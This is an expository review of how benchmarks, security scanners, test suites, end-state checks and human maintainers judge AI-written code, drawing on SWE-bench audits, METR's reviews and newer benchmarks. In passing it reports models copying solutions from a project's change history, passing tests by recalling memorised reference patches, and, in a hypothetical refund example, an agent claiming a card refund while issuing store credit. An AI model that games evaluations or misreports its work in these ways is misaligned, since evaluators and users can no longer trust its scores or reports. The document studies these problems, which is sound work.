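A program can work correctly in normal use and still be open to attack. For example, a document importer may unpack ordinary archives correctly but let a malicious one overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. *BaxBench* (2025) measured how common this is by having models write the server side of web applications for 392 tasks, then attacking the resulting programs. Attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked.

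*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) contains 450 tasks in seven languages, built from 150 vulnerabilities in real software. Agents rewrite one function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, following instructions that describe what the code should do but never mention security. Hidden tests check whether the code works and replay an attack. Six recent agents produced working code for 74% to 91% of the tasks, but the best, running Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. Because the benchmark favours difficult cases and each one contains a known trap, the result doesn't measure what share of ordinary agent-written code is insecure.

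Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, sampled 200 public web applications in which agents had written at least 90% of the code. AI auditors searched each one for vulnerabilities, and people reviewed the findings and confirmed 1,186 of them. At least one vulnerability was confirmed in 91% of the applications. Many of the vulnerabilities involved access control, such as flaws that let a visitor read other customers' records. The study had no comparison group of applications written by people, so it can't show whether agents do worse.

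### What security scanners find and miss

Static analysers for security, often called scanners, search code for known weaknesses. Bandit parses a Python program and runs a set of small checks on its structure, such as one for `eval`, which runs text as code. Semgrep compares code with written patterns. CodeQL can follow a value through several functions, such as from a web form to a database query. These rules can't detect that an application should have asked for a password, because that depends on the application's purpose.

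In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) compared alerts from Semgrep and Bandit with separate verdicts on whether Python programs were secure. The verdicts came from security tests in SecEvalPlus, attacks in BaxBench and a language-model judge in RiskyPy. The table covers the working programs written by one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Its last column is calculated from the counts behind the published percentages.

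| Benchmark | Working programs | Insecure | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 347 | 62% | 4% | 2% |
| BaxBench | 166 | 41% | 32% | 36% |
| RiskyPy | 211 | 46% | 94% | 86% |

On SecEvalPlus the scanners had a false acceptance rate of about 96%, because many of the weaknesses have no recognisable pattern in the text. On BaxBench they flagged secure programs slightly more often than insecure ones. The tasks there require the server to accept connections from any network address so that the tests can reach it, and one Semgrep rule flags this. The scanners flagged a high share of RiskyPy's insecure programs because its makers chose tasks on which scanners raise alerts, but the scanners also flagged most of the secure ones. The verdicts on RiskyPy are also the least certain, since two experts who labelled 50 of its programs agreed on only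 33. A tool like CodeQL might do better, but the team needed scanners fast enough to run after every line.

False alarms do more damage when a model acts on them. Lunghi and colleagues interrupted models when Semgrep raised an alert and told them to follow Semgrep's advice only if it didn't conflict with the task. In 79 of 83 cases the models still removed the network setting that the BaxBench tasks required. The models wrote single files and couldn't run them, whereas an agent that tried to connect to its own server might have noticed the mistake.

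A capable model benefited where the alerts matched the tasks better. On RiskyPy, scanner alerts raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that were both working and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. The share rose almost as much, to 63.5%, when the model criticised and revised its own code without a scanner, but this took about ten times as much output. Two older Qwen models didn't improve significantly. They often removed the risky code and failed to build a working replacement.

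The apparent benefit was much larger when measured by scanner alerts than by a separate judge. The team made 12 comparisons on RiskyPy, testing four ways of using the alerts with each of three models. The share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12, but the share of working programs that the judge rated secure rose significantly in only two. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites another study in which relying on scanners alone overstated security by a factor of 7 to 21. In that study, between 37% and 60% of the programs counted as secure did not work.

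## Audits of test suites: wrong code that passes and right code that fails

A good test suite can show whether a patch fixes a bug, which compilers and scanners can't do because they check code without running it. Much of the evidence on how often test suites pass wrong code or fail right code comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents, and its successors.

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task combines an issue (a user's bug report or request) with the pull request that resolved it (the changes a human programmer submitted to the project). The programmer's code is the reference patch, and the programmer's tests are the check. An agent receives the issue and the old code but never sees the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent's patch must pass the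 tests that fail on the old code but pass with the reference patch, as well as regression tests, which pass with or without the reference patch.

The faulty median function from the previous section returned 3 for the list 1, 2, 3, 10. The first group might contain a test that expects 2.5 for that list, and the second a test that expects 2 for the list 1, 2, 3. Suppose an agent's patch averages the second and third values of every even-length list. It passes both tests but gives the wrong median for a list of six numbers, so this is a false acceptance. Suppose instead that the human programmer put the averaging into a new function called `middle_pair` and wrote a test that calls it. A correct patch without a function of that name fails, which is a false rejection.

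The original SWE-bench had many unfair tests and vague issues. To remove them, OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. Announcements of new models soon regularly included Verified scores.

### Wrong patches that pass

The simplest way to find false acceptances is to write more tests. The 2023 project EvalPlus expanded the tests for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks, by up to 80 times. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan used its larger test sets.

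A program can easily generate thousands of inputs for a short function, but whole software projects are harder to test. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, tried two existing test generators on 133 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. One kept crashing and produced tests for only three patches, while the other produced tests for 40. None of the tests revealed a difference between an agent's patch and the reference patch.

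Reading patches by hand works but is slow. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early study whose researchers read 251 patches by SWE-agent with GPT-4 and judged that 12.75% passed the tests but were wrong. In about a third of the cases, the issue contained the complete solution, so some correct patches were weak evidence of the agent's ability.

Wang and colleagues examined 877 passing patches from three agents. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the pull request changed. When the researchers also ran the project's other test files, 68 patches (7.8%) failed. To count only real failures, they had already excluded tests of coding style and tests that gave unstable results. One of the failing patches changed how the web framework Django encodes user session data in an older format. It passed the official check but failed a test in another file because Django's existing decoder was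 incompatible with the new encoding.

To find errors that no existing test covers, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which compares the behaviour of an agent's patch with that of the reference patch. PatchDiff records which functions lead to the changed code when the project's tests run. It then gives a language model both patches and the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes with one patch and fails with the other. It runs each test that does so 20 times with each patch to exclude unstable results. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%.

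A difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers read 77 of the 260 patches closely. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a Python library for algebra. With automatic simplification switched off, SymPy failed to create ordinary points and wrongly reported that their coordinates were imaginary. The reference patch corrected the check for imaginary numbers. The agent's patch skipped that check whenever simplification was off, so SymPy then accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The official tests did not cover this case.

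In one undecided case, Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, crashed when users tried to save certain figures to a file. The reference patch and the agent's patch both stopped the crash, but only with the reference patch did a reloaded figure still give access to its canvas, the object that Matplotlib draws on. The issue has no mention of the canvas, so nobody can tell from it whether the agent's patch was good enough.

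Wang and colleagues used the 22 clear errors and the full developer test results to estimate that 11.0% of all passing patches were wrong, which raised the agents' scores by about 6.4 percentage points. This estimate counts the 51 undecided patches as right. If they were all wrong, the same calculation would give about 31%. Better tests wouldn't narrow this range much, because there is no statement of what the users wanted.

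In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote wrong patches to find out which tests were missing. Their software first has a language model write extra tests for the issue. It then finds the lines of code that affect the change or depend on it, and has the model write tests for the lines that no test reaches.

A test can run the line that calculates a total without checking the total. In the second stage, therefore, the model adds a subtle fault to the reference patch, and the software looks for faulty versions that still pass. This is a form of mutation testing, a technique from the 1970s in which testers plant faults to see whether a test suite catches them. Three language models vote on whether each altered patch is wrong or a correct alternative. The model then writes tests to reject wrong patches that passed and loosens tests that failed correct ones. The extra tests from the first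 stage overturned at least one agent's passing patch in 198 of the 500 tasks, and the second stage raised this to 251.

The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously passing patches by the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, and all 30 agents changed rank. UTBoost, an earlier project that also used a language model to add tests, had rejected only 105 of the same patches.

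| Audit of SWE-bench Verified | Passing patches | Share judged wrong | Average fall in score, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, all existing developer tests | 877 | 7.8% | 4.5 |
| Wang and colleagues, with PatchDiff and close reading of 77 patches | 877 | 11.0% (estimate) | 6.4 |
| Yu and colleagues, new tests | 11,041 | 19.8% | 14.6 |

The higher figure from Yu and colleagues may reflect better tests, different agents or a stricter definition of a wrong patch. It is debatable whether the patches in their main example are wrong. The example is a request to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agents' patches leave this out and fail when the password is a number, a case the old tests didn't cover. Yu and colleagues count all 25 as wrong. But the issue, at least as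 they summarise it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so Wang and colleagues might have classed these patches as undecided.

Tests that a model writes with the reference patch in view can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues inspected their tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 tasks with tests tied to details of the reference patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the results above. The paper presents 53 out of 500, or 10.6%, as a rate of false rejection. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a review of such studies, points out that this is the share of tasks with a faulty new test, which is a poor guide to how many correct patches those tests would reject. If we leave out the 53 tasks, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, about 15% of the original total. Two of the researchers also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error, mostly faulty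 logic and incomplete fixes. Their categories add up to 100% and don't include patches that were correct after all, so this doesn't give a rate of false rejection either.

The percentages in the table are shares of the patches that passed, so they are not false acceptance rates (α), which are shares of the wrong patches. We can estimate a rough α for the leading agent, which passed 394 of the 500 tasks under the old tests and 311 under the new ones. If those 311 patches are right and all the others are wrong, the old tests accepted 83 of the 189 wrong patches, so α is about 44%. If the old tests also rejected some right patches, there were fewer wrong patches in total and α was higher.

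A patch that passes the stronger tests may still contain an error that they don't cover. The project's maintainers may also decline to merge it, as METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found for many passing patches.

### Right patches that fail

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported.

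The engineers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks, or 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution that the issue didn't specify. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the issue didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

OpenAI's example of the first fault comes from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of a project's classes. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes in Python code about what kind of value a variable holds, and wanted a text variable to appear in the diagram as `a : String`. The programmer who resolved the issue wrote a new function called `get_annotation`. The test file imports this function by name, although the issue never mentions it. If an agent wrote a function called `read_hint` instead, Python would stop with an error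 at the import line and the tests of the diagram would never run, even if pyreverse drew the diagram correctly.

The example of the second fault comes from SymPy. Its function `nthroot_mod` solves equations such as x⁵ = 289 mod 17, where "mod 17" means that only the remainder after division by 17 counts. Because 289 is 17 × 17, the remainder is 0 and x = 0 is a solution, but the function didn't return it. The task description covers only this omission. But the original pull request resolved three issues, and also made the function work when the number after "mod" isn't prime, such as 15. The tests cover all three issues, so in OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the omission correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

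A model that remembers the original change can pass such tests anyway. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from around version 4.1 and decided to add it. The same model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI also had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each reproduced details of some tasks or reference patches word for word. False rejections therefore lower scores less for models that saw the answers in training.

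The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the whole benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, which is close to the best score at the time. An error rate of 16% is large when the leading models differ by a point or two, though Epoch AI, a research group, had described Verified's error rate as relatively low, and a reader might still describe 16% that way.

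OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. o3 solved them consistently, so their tests evidently accept some solutions, but they may also accept wrong ones. An audit that starts from failures mostly finds tests that are too strict. Yu and colleagues started from passing patches on the same benchmark and found weak tests in about half of the tasks.

### A replacement with similar faults

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Pro also takes its tasks from the history of real projects, but not all of those projects are in Python. It has 731 public tasks. Scale Labs initially reported a best score of 23.3%, from GPT-5, on its own page for the benchmark. Eight months later, the best models reached 80.3%.

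The benchmark's makers had tried to prevent unfair tests by adding a list of requirements to each task, with details of the reference patch that an agent might need. The day after OpenAI's announcement, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. Many of the lists contained details that no test checked, and many of the tests barely checked the requested feature. In one task from NodeBB, a program for running online forums, invited users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one.

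In a task from another project, flipt, the tests require a wrong answer. The code has an operator that should return true when a value is not in a list. One test checks 3 against the list 5, 3.14159, 4 and passes only if the operator returns false, even though 3 is not in the list. The project's programmers made this mistake and later corrected it, but the benchmark had copied the tests from the earlier version. PatchDiff would not help here, because it would flag a correct patch for behaving differently from the faulty reference.

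OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, audited Pro. An automatic filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286. OpenAI then had these reviewed twice. In one review, agents inspected the project's code, ran its tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. This review judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers examined each flagged task and formed a view before they saw the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

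Some faults are tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task from the OpenLibrary project whose instructions called for one space where the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

The two reviews disagreed most about tests that are too weak. The engineers chose this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents' review for 4.1%. Language models that audit benchmarks may generally have trouble spotting weak tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes one automatic auditor that agreed with human annotators about the clarity of the issue on 87.3% of tasks, but about the quality of the tests on only 68.5%. Deciding that an instruction is vague mostly takes careful reading, while deciding that a test is weak requires the auditor to imagine a wrong patch that would pass it.

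Neither of OpenAI's reviews covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not selected, so the figures exclude any faults in those tasks. Outsiders can't easily check the results. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its conclusions on both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. He wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that lists what reviewers removed, the tests' unstated requirements and the scores on the cleaner tasks alone.

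A commenter on the LessWrong post had audited all of Pro and considered 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter reported the problem to the benchmark's makers and got no reply. Several repaired versions have since appeared. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* describes one, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, whose makers collected 119 tasks publicly reported as faulty and revised 102 of them. They revised 75 of these because the tests required a particular string, type, order or treatment of extreme values that the task didn't specify.

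*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) removed 89 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and repaired another 391, changing about two-thirds of the benchmark. An agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference patch, and a person reviewed what it flagged. Four combinations of agent and model also attempted every task, and a language-model judge decided whether the agent or the task was to blame for each failure. The two-thirds figure is compatible with OpenAI's 30%, since a task can benefit from a repair without being unusable.

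### Why tests for one change make poor general standards

Programmers write the tests in a pull request for a solution they already have, to confirm that it works and to catch later changes that break it. The tests can call the solution's internal functions directly or compare its error messages word for word, which does no harm as long as the project contains only that solution. Programmers also settle details with the project's maintainers and sometimes fix neighbouring problems in the same pull request, so the tests cover things that the original issue never mentioned. OpenAI traces the overly strict tests in Pro to this way of writing tests.

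The weak tests have the same origin. Programmers tend to test for mistakes that seem likely in their own solutions, and an agent with a different solution makes different mistakes. Other programmers review the pull request before the project accepts it, so the tests don't have to catch everything. Sometimes the change to a test has nothing to do with the new feature. The LessWrong post suggests that this may have happened in the NodeBB task, where somebody had adapted existing tests to a function's new inputs without adding a test for registration.

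Auditors who fix only one kind of error can easily make the other worse. A test that requires an exact error message will reject some incorrect patches, but also some correct ones that word the message differently. If the auditors delete the check, the correct patches pass, but a patch that raises the wrong error may pass too. Yu and colleagues' software guards against this by running its tests on altered patches that are still correct as well as on incorrect ones. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) presents an auditing agent that gives each task two labels, one for whether the description contains what a programmer needs and one for whether the tests are adequate.

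### Newer benchmarks

OpenAI named no successor to Pro, and asked for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced Pro in its index of coding agents in June 2026. It did so for a different reason, which was that some models had copied the solution from the project's record of past changes. Even a fair test can pass a copied solution, because it checks the patch and not where the patch came from.

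The replacement was DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve. Epoch AI describes it as 113 new tasks in 91 open-source projects, each with a hand-written check that tests observable behaviour, so the agent is free to choose an implementation. The tasks weren't taken from existing pull requests, so models can't have seen the answers in training or find them in a project's history.

Datacurve compared its DeepSWE benchmark with Pro on 30 random tasks from each, with three runs by each of ten model configurations. A language-model judge decided whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected right ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Because the audit chose tasks at random and checked both passes and failures, it could find both kinds of error.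 But it relied on the judge being right, and Datacurve was grading its own product against a rival.

The two error rates together determine how far a benchmark's score strays from the truth. If an agent solves a share p of the tasks, its expected score is

$$p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha$$

Datacurve's figures for Pro give α = 0.085 and β = 0.24. At these rates, an agent that solves 90% of the tasks would score about 69%, and one that solves 10% would score about 15%. The errors cancel out when an agent solves about 26% of the tasks. The benchmark overstates solve rates below that level and understates those above it. The early scores on Pro, around 23%, may therefore have been roughly right only because the errors nearly cancelled out, while later scores showed only part of the progress.

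With β at 24%, a perfect agent would score only 76%, yet the best reported score on Pro is 80.3%. The sample of 30 tasks may have overstated β by chance, or the judge may have wrongly counted some failed patches as correct. The best models may also have met unstated requirements because they had memorized or copied the original change, in which case a β measured on other models would be too high for them.

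Later audits of DeepSWE mostly support Datacurve's view of its tests. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) had a language model score official tests on qualities such as how much they check and whether they depend on one implementation. It kept 110 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks but only 461 of the 731 in Pro. However, *TestJack* (2026) found that the instructions for 29 DeepSWE tasks had at least one ambiguous requirement, meaning that the prompt doesn't state it and most of the models with passing patches ignored it. The official tests pass patches that ignore these requirements, so the ambiguity isn't evidence of false rejection, but auditors can't say for certain whether some of the passing patches are right. The 51 undecided patches in the study by Wang and colleagues had the same problem.

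Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), another new benchmark, bases its checks on criteria that maintainers of open-source projects wrote, covering design as well as correctness. Some criteria are blocking, so a patch that fails any of them scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, when the benchmark was released in October 2026.

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, gives an agent a program that it can run but not read, along with the documentation. The agent must write a new program that behaves the same way. If the agent is unsure how the program should handle a case, it can run the original and see, so few requirements need to stay hidden. The tests were also written by an agent. According to Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, each test had to pass on the original program and fail on a dummy. This excludes tests that any program would pass, but a test can reject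 a dummy and still accept a program with one subtle fault. Yu and colleagues had to write programs of that kind on purpose.

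## Human review of work that automated checks had judged

The maintainers who decide which changes a project accepts can reject a patch that passes every test. To measure how often they would, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recruited two active maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation generator Sphinx, and one of the testing tool pytest. The four reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The agents ran on GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's counts for each model suggest that 265 of the patches had passed the tests and 31 had failed.

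The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason. METR did not tell them who had written it, and mixed in 47 human patches drawn at random from those the projects had previously accepted. A maintainer might still have identified the author by remembering a human patch or recognising an agent's style. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automated checks, but they knew that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. Maintainers often saw several patches for the same issue, but METR found no sign that this made them stricter or more lenient.

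### The human baseline

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although their projects had once accepted all of them. A rejection is therefore weak evidence that a patch is bad. To allow for this, METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, 60 of its patches pass the tests, and the maintainers accept 24. The adjustment raises its acceptance rate from 24% to 35%. Its test pass rate stays at 60% because every human patch passes the tests, so the gap between the two rates shrinks from 36 points to 25.

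METR's averages were close to these. The gap was 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it, with a standard error of 2.7. The two gaps imply an average test score of about 58% and an acceptance rate of about 23%, so the maintainers accepted roughly four in ten patches that passed. The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good agent patch as a good human one. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could be between about 55% and 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Over that range, the gap would be about 16 to 30 points. It would disappear only if maintainers accepted 39% of human patches, which seems implausibly low.

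To test whether the maintainers were rejecting patches over minor details, METR asked them what percentage of the way each patch was to one they would merge. Human patches averaged about 90%, so many of the rejected ones were nearly good enough. But when METR counted every patch above 80% as a success, the agents' adjusted results hardly changed.

METR also converted the scores into time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. These figures are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length. It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but the difference was no longer significant when METR included only models that had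 led the field at their release.

### Why maintainers said no

The maintainers chose from three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't fix the issue, it broke other code, or it fixed the issue with code that was too long or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't work. They accepted few additional patches from Claude Opus 4, though many of its failures were now only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models in this area.

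The 24-point gap therefore combines faulty patches that passed the tests with working patches that the maintainers didn't want. In the audits by Wang and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, between 7.8% and 19.8% of passing patches were judged wrong. METR's maintainers rejected roughly half of the passing patches, even after the adjustment. The audits covered other agents and projects, but the difference suggests that much of the gap comes from working code that the maintainers rejected.

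METR does not claim that the models could not do better. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The study also covered only one benchmark and one agent setup, and the issues were old. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that Joel Becker, one of the study's four researchers, expects rapid progress to close even a tenfold gap quickly.

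### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated METR's design with models released after Claude Sonnet 4.5. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, where programs and a language-model judge apply the maintainers' criteria. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the C++ project jsonschema in which the agent had to create a function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error stream.

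A user would see the same text either way, so a test of the output passes. But if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer made this a blocking criterion. Opus 4.8, the best model at the time, scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. Four months later, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on an updated version, according to Cognition. Newer models still break rules that maintainers care about. But the tasks are deliberately difficult and no maintainer reviewed the finished patches, so we can't compare these scores with METR's gap.

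Some of the maintainers' demands can become tests. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected requests that reviewers made in real projects. For example, a contributor to Pydantic, a library for checking data, added a feature in a way that changed a public format. A reviewer objected that this would break other people's programs and suggested a new parameter instead. One test can check that the feature works, and another can check that programs written for the old format still run.

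He and colleagues built 303 tasks around such requests and gave them to agents running on four models. The agents produced 644 working repairs, but 221 of them (34%) broke the reviewer's constraint, even though the agents had been given it. The share is probably lower in ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks in which a working repair could break the constraint.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) followed developers who switched to a newer Claude model. In the week before switching, they already got 95% of their pull requests merged within seven days and 78% within an hour. In six upgrades, the new model scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, but the merge rate did not change significantly in any of them.

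A merge rate of 95% leaves little room for improvement and is far above the four in ten that METR's maintainers accepted. The two results are compatible, because developers who use an agent every day probably correct its work before they open a pull request, and a merge within an hour may involve only a quick look.

### Two estimates of how often tests are unfair

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues. They found valid patches for only one of the 27 issues (3.7%). This seems inconsistent with the audit in which OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks from the same benchmark.

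Most of the difference comes from OpenAI auditing only tasks that its model o3 often failed. The flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, and at that rate four or five of METR's 27 issues would be flawed.

OpenAI and METR also counted different things. OpenAI counted a task as flawed whether or not any agent had written a correct patch for it. METR counted an issue only if a patch failed the tests and a maintainer would still have merged it. The maintainers accepted about four in ten of the agent patches that passed. If they accepted the same share of patches that failed because of an unfair test, then even if the agents had fixed every bug, four or five flawed issues would yield about two acceptances, which is close to the one METR found.

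The sample is too small to show much more, since one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. METR also did not pick the issues at random, and they did not cover Pylint, SymPy or Django, the projects from which OpenAI drew its examples of unfair tests. Correcting for the one case in 27 made little difference to the 24-point gap, but if unfair tests are more common than METR's sample suggests, some of the failed patches deserved a merge and the real gap is smaller.

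### Comparing a database before and after

Agents that operate software often produce no code to test, so an end-state check replaces the test suite. Suppose a customer returns a lamp to an online shop and asks for the 40 euros to be refunded to the card used to buy it. The agent replies that the money is on its way. The checker has one copy of the database from before the conversation and another in which someone has carried out the refund correctly.

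| Record | Before | Expected | After the agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the lamp order | Delivered | Refunded | Refunded |
| Refund to the card | None | €40 | None |
| Customer's store credit | €0 | €0 | €40 |
| Status of the customer's other order | Shipped | Shipped | Shipped |

The agent gave store credit, so two records differ from the expected ones and the agent fails the check. It would have passed a check that read only the lamp order's status. Comparing every record also catches side effects that nobody thought to list, such as cancelling the customer's other order.

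In tau-bench, a 2024 benchmark for customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer, the agent changes records through tools, and a program compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would produce. This works only if the task has one correct final state. If the customer would be happy with a refund either to the card or as store credit, the comparison rejects one of two good outcomes. The final database also doesn't show whether the agent asked for the customer's consent before issuing the refund.

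OSWorld, another benchmark from 2024, tests agents on desktop computers, where no single database holds everything. Each task therefore has its own checking script, which might open a saved spreadsheet or read a browser's settings after the agent stops.

### When fixed checks agree with people

Writing scripts by hand for every task is slow. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used agents to write them for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop programs. Each task has about seven separate checks, which read the program's own data where possible.

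The researchers then compared these checks with human verdicts on 120 completed runs. The hard-coded checks agreed with the human verdicts on 113 runs. A language-model judge, which used the same checklists but worked from screenshots and a log of the agent's actions, agreed on 95. In one example, an agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two neighbouring spreadsheet cells but put both words into the first. In a screenshot, this looks almost the same as the correct result, but a program that reads the cells can tell them apart.

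Before repairs, the checks agreed with people less often, on 85.2% of the same 120 runs, which was only slightly better than the judge. In one case, an agent had correctly tagged three photographs in darktable, a program for organising photographs, but the check looked for the tags in a file where darktable no longer stored them, so it marked four of the task's ten criteria as failed.

Wei and colleagues looked for such faults by running an agent on 450 simple tasks and investigating wherever the check and a language-model judge disagreed. The check was at fault in 76 tasks, and the software repaired it in 68 of them. Agreement with people then rose to 94.1%. The judge was less accurate than the checks overall, but it still helped find bugs in them.

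The lead over the judge applies to tasks that suit code. Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks with criteria that code couldn't reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joins the right two boxes.

Fixed rules did worse in AgentRewardBench (2025), where experts reviewed recorded runs of agents on websites and judged many runs successful that the rules had failed. Rules for web tasks often require an exact phrase in the answer or a particular final page. An agent that words the answer differently or finishes on another page fails even if it did what the user wanted. Wei and colleagues avoided much of this problem by keeping only tasks whose results a program could read and by repairing checks that wrongly failed an agent.

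The human verdicts may also have measured different things. The OpenComputer study compared people's answers with the program's on each checklist item. High agreement means the program applies the checklist accurately, but the checklist might still leave out something the user needed. An expert who judges a whole web task can notice such an omission, or accept a good result that the rules did not allow for.

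### What reviewers notice and where they disagree

Maintainers have to keep working with a patch's code after it passes the tests, so they care about unneeded edits even when those do no immediate harm. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) found 2,717 unneeded edits in 6,724 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified. Removing them automatically is hard. In a simulation, software kept only the edits that the agents' own tests seemed to require. It removed 70% of the unneeded edits, but more than 40% of the edits it removed were needed.

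Even a machine-checked proof can need revision. Mathlib is a large library of mathematics written in Lean, and its maintainers often ask for changes to contributions that already compile. *MathlibPR* (2026) gave language models two versions of a contribution, an earlier one that compiled and the one that the maintainers finally accepted. The models barely beat chance at identifying the accepted version, so they were poor substitutes for the reviewers.

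Reviewers also miss faults that a simple measurement would catch. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 patches that agents had written to make software faster and that maintainers had merged. Nine gave no significant speedup or slowed the program down. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. Reading a patch is a poor way to judge its effect on speed, and a benchmark the maintainers could rerun would have given them better evidence.

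Programmers often disagree about whether a patch is correct. In an experiment described in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers judging each one. All five agreed on 118 patches, or 62.4%. Agreement would be about this low even if each developer independently departed from the usual verdict on just 9% of patches. In practice, the disagreements probably cluster on difficult patches, where a single reviewer's verdict is least reliable.

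None of those developers maintained the projects, so they had to guess at some of the requirements. METR's maintainers knew their projects well, but only one judged each patch. Their 32% rejection rate for human patches could therefore reflect differences of taste between maintainers, or standards that had changed since the projects accepted the code.

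## Case reports of machine-checked proofs

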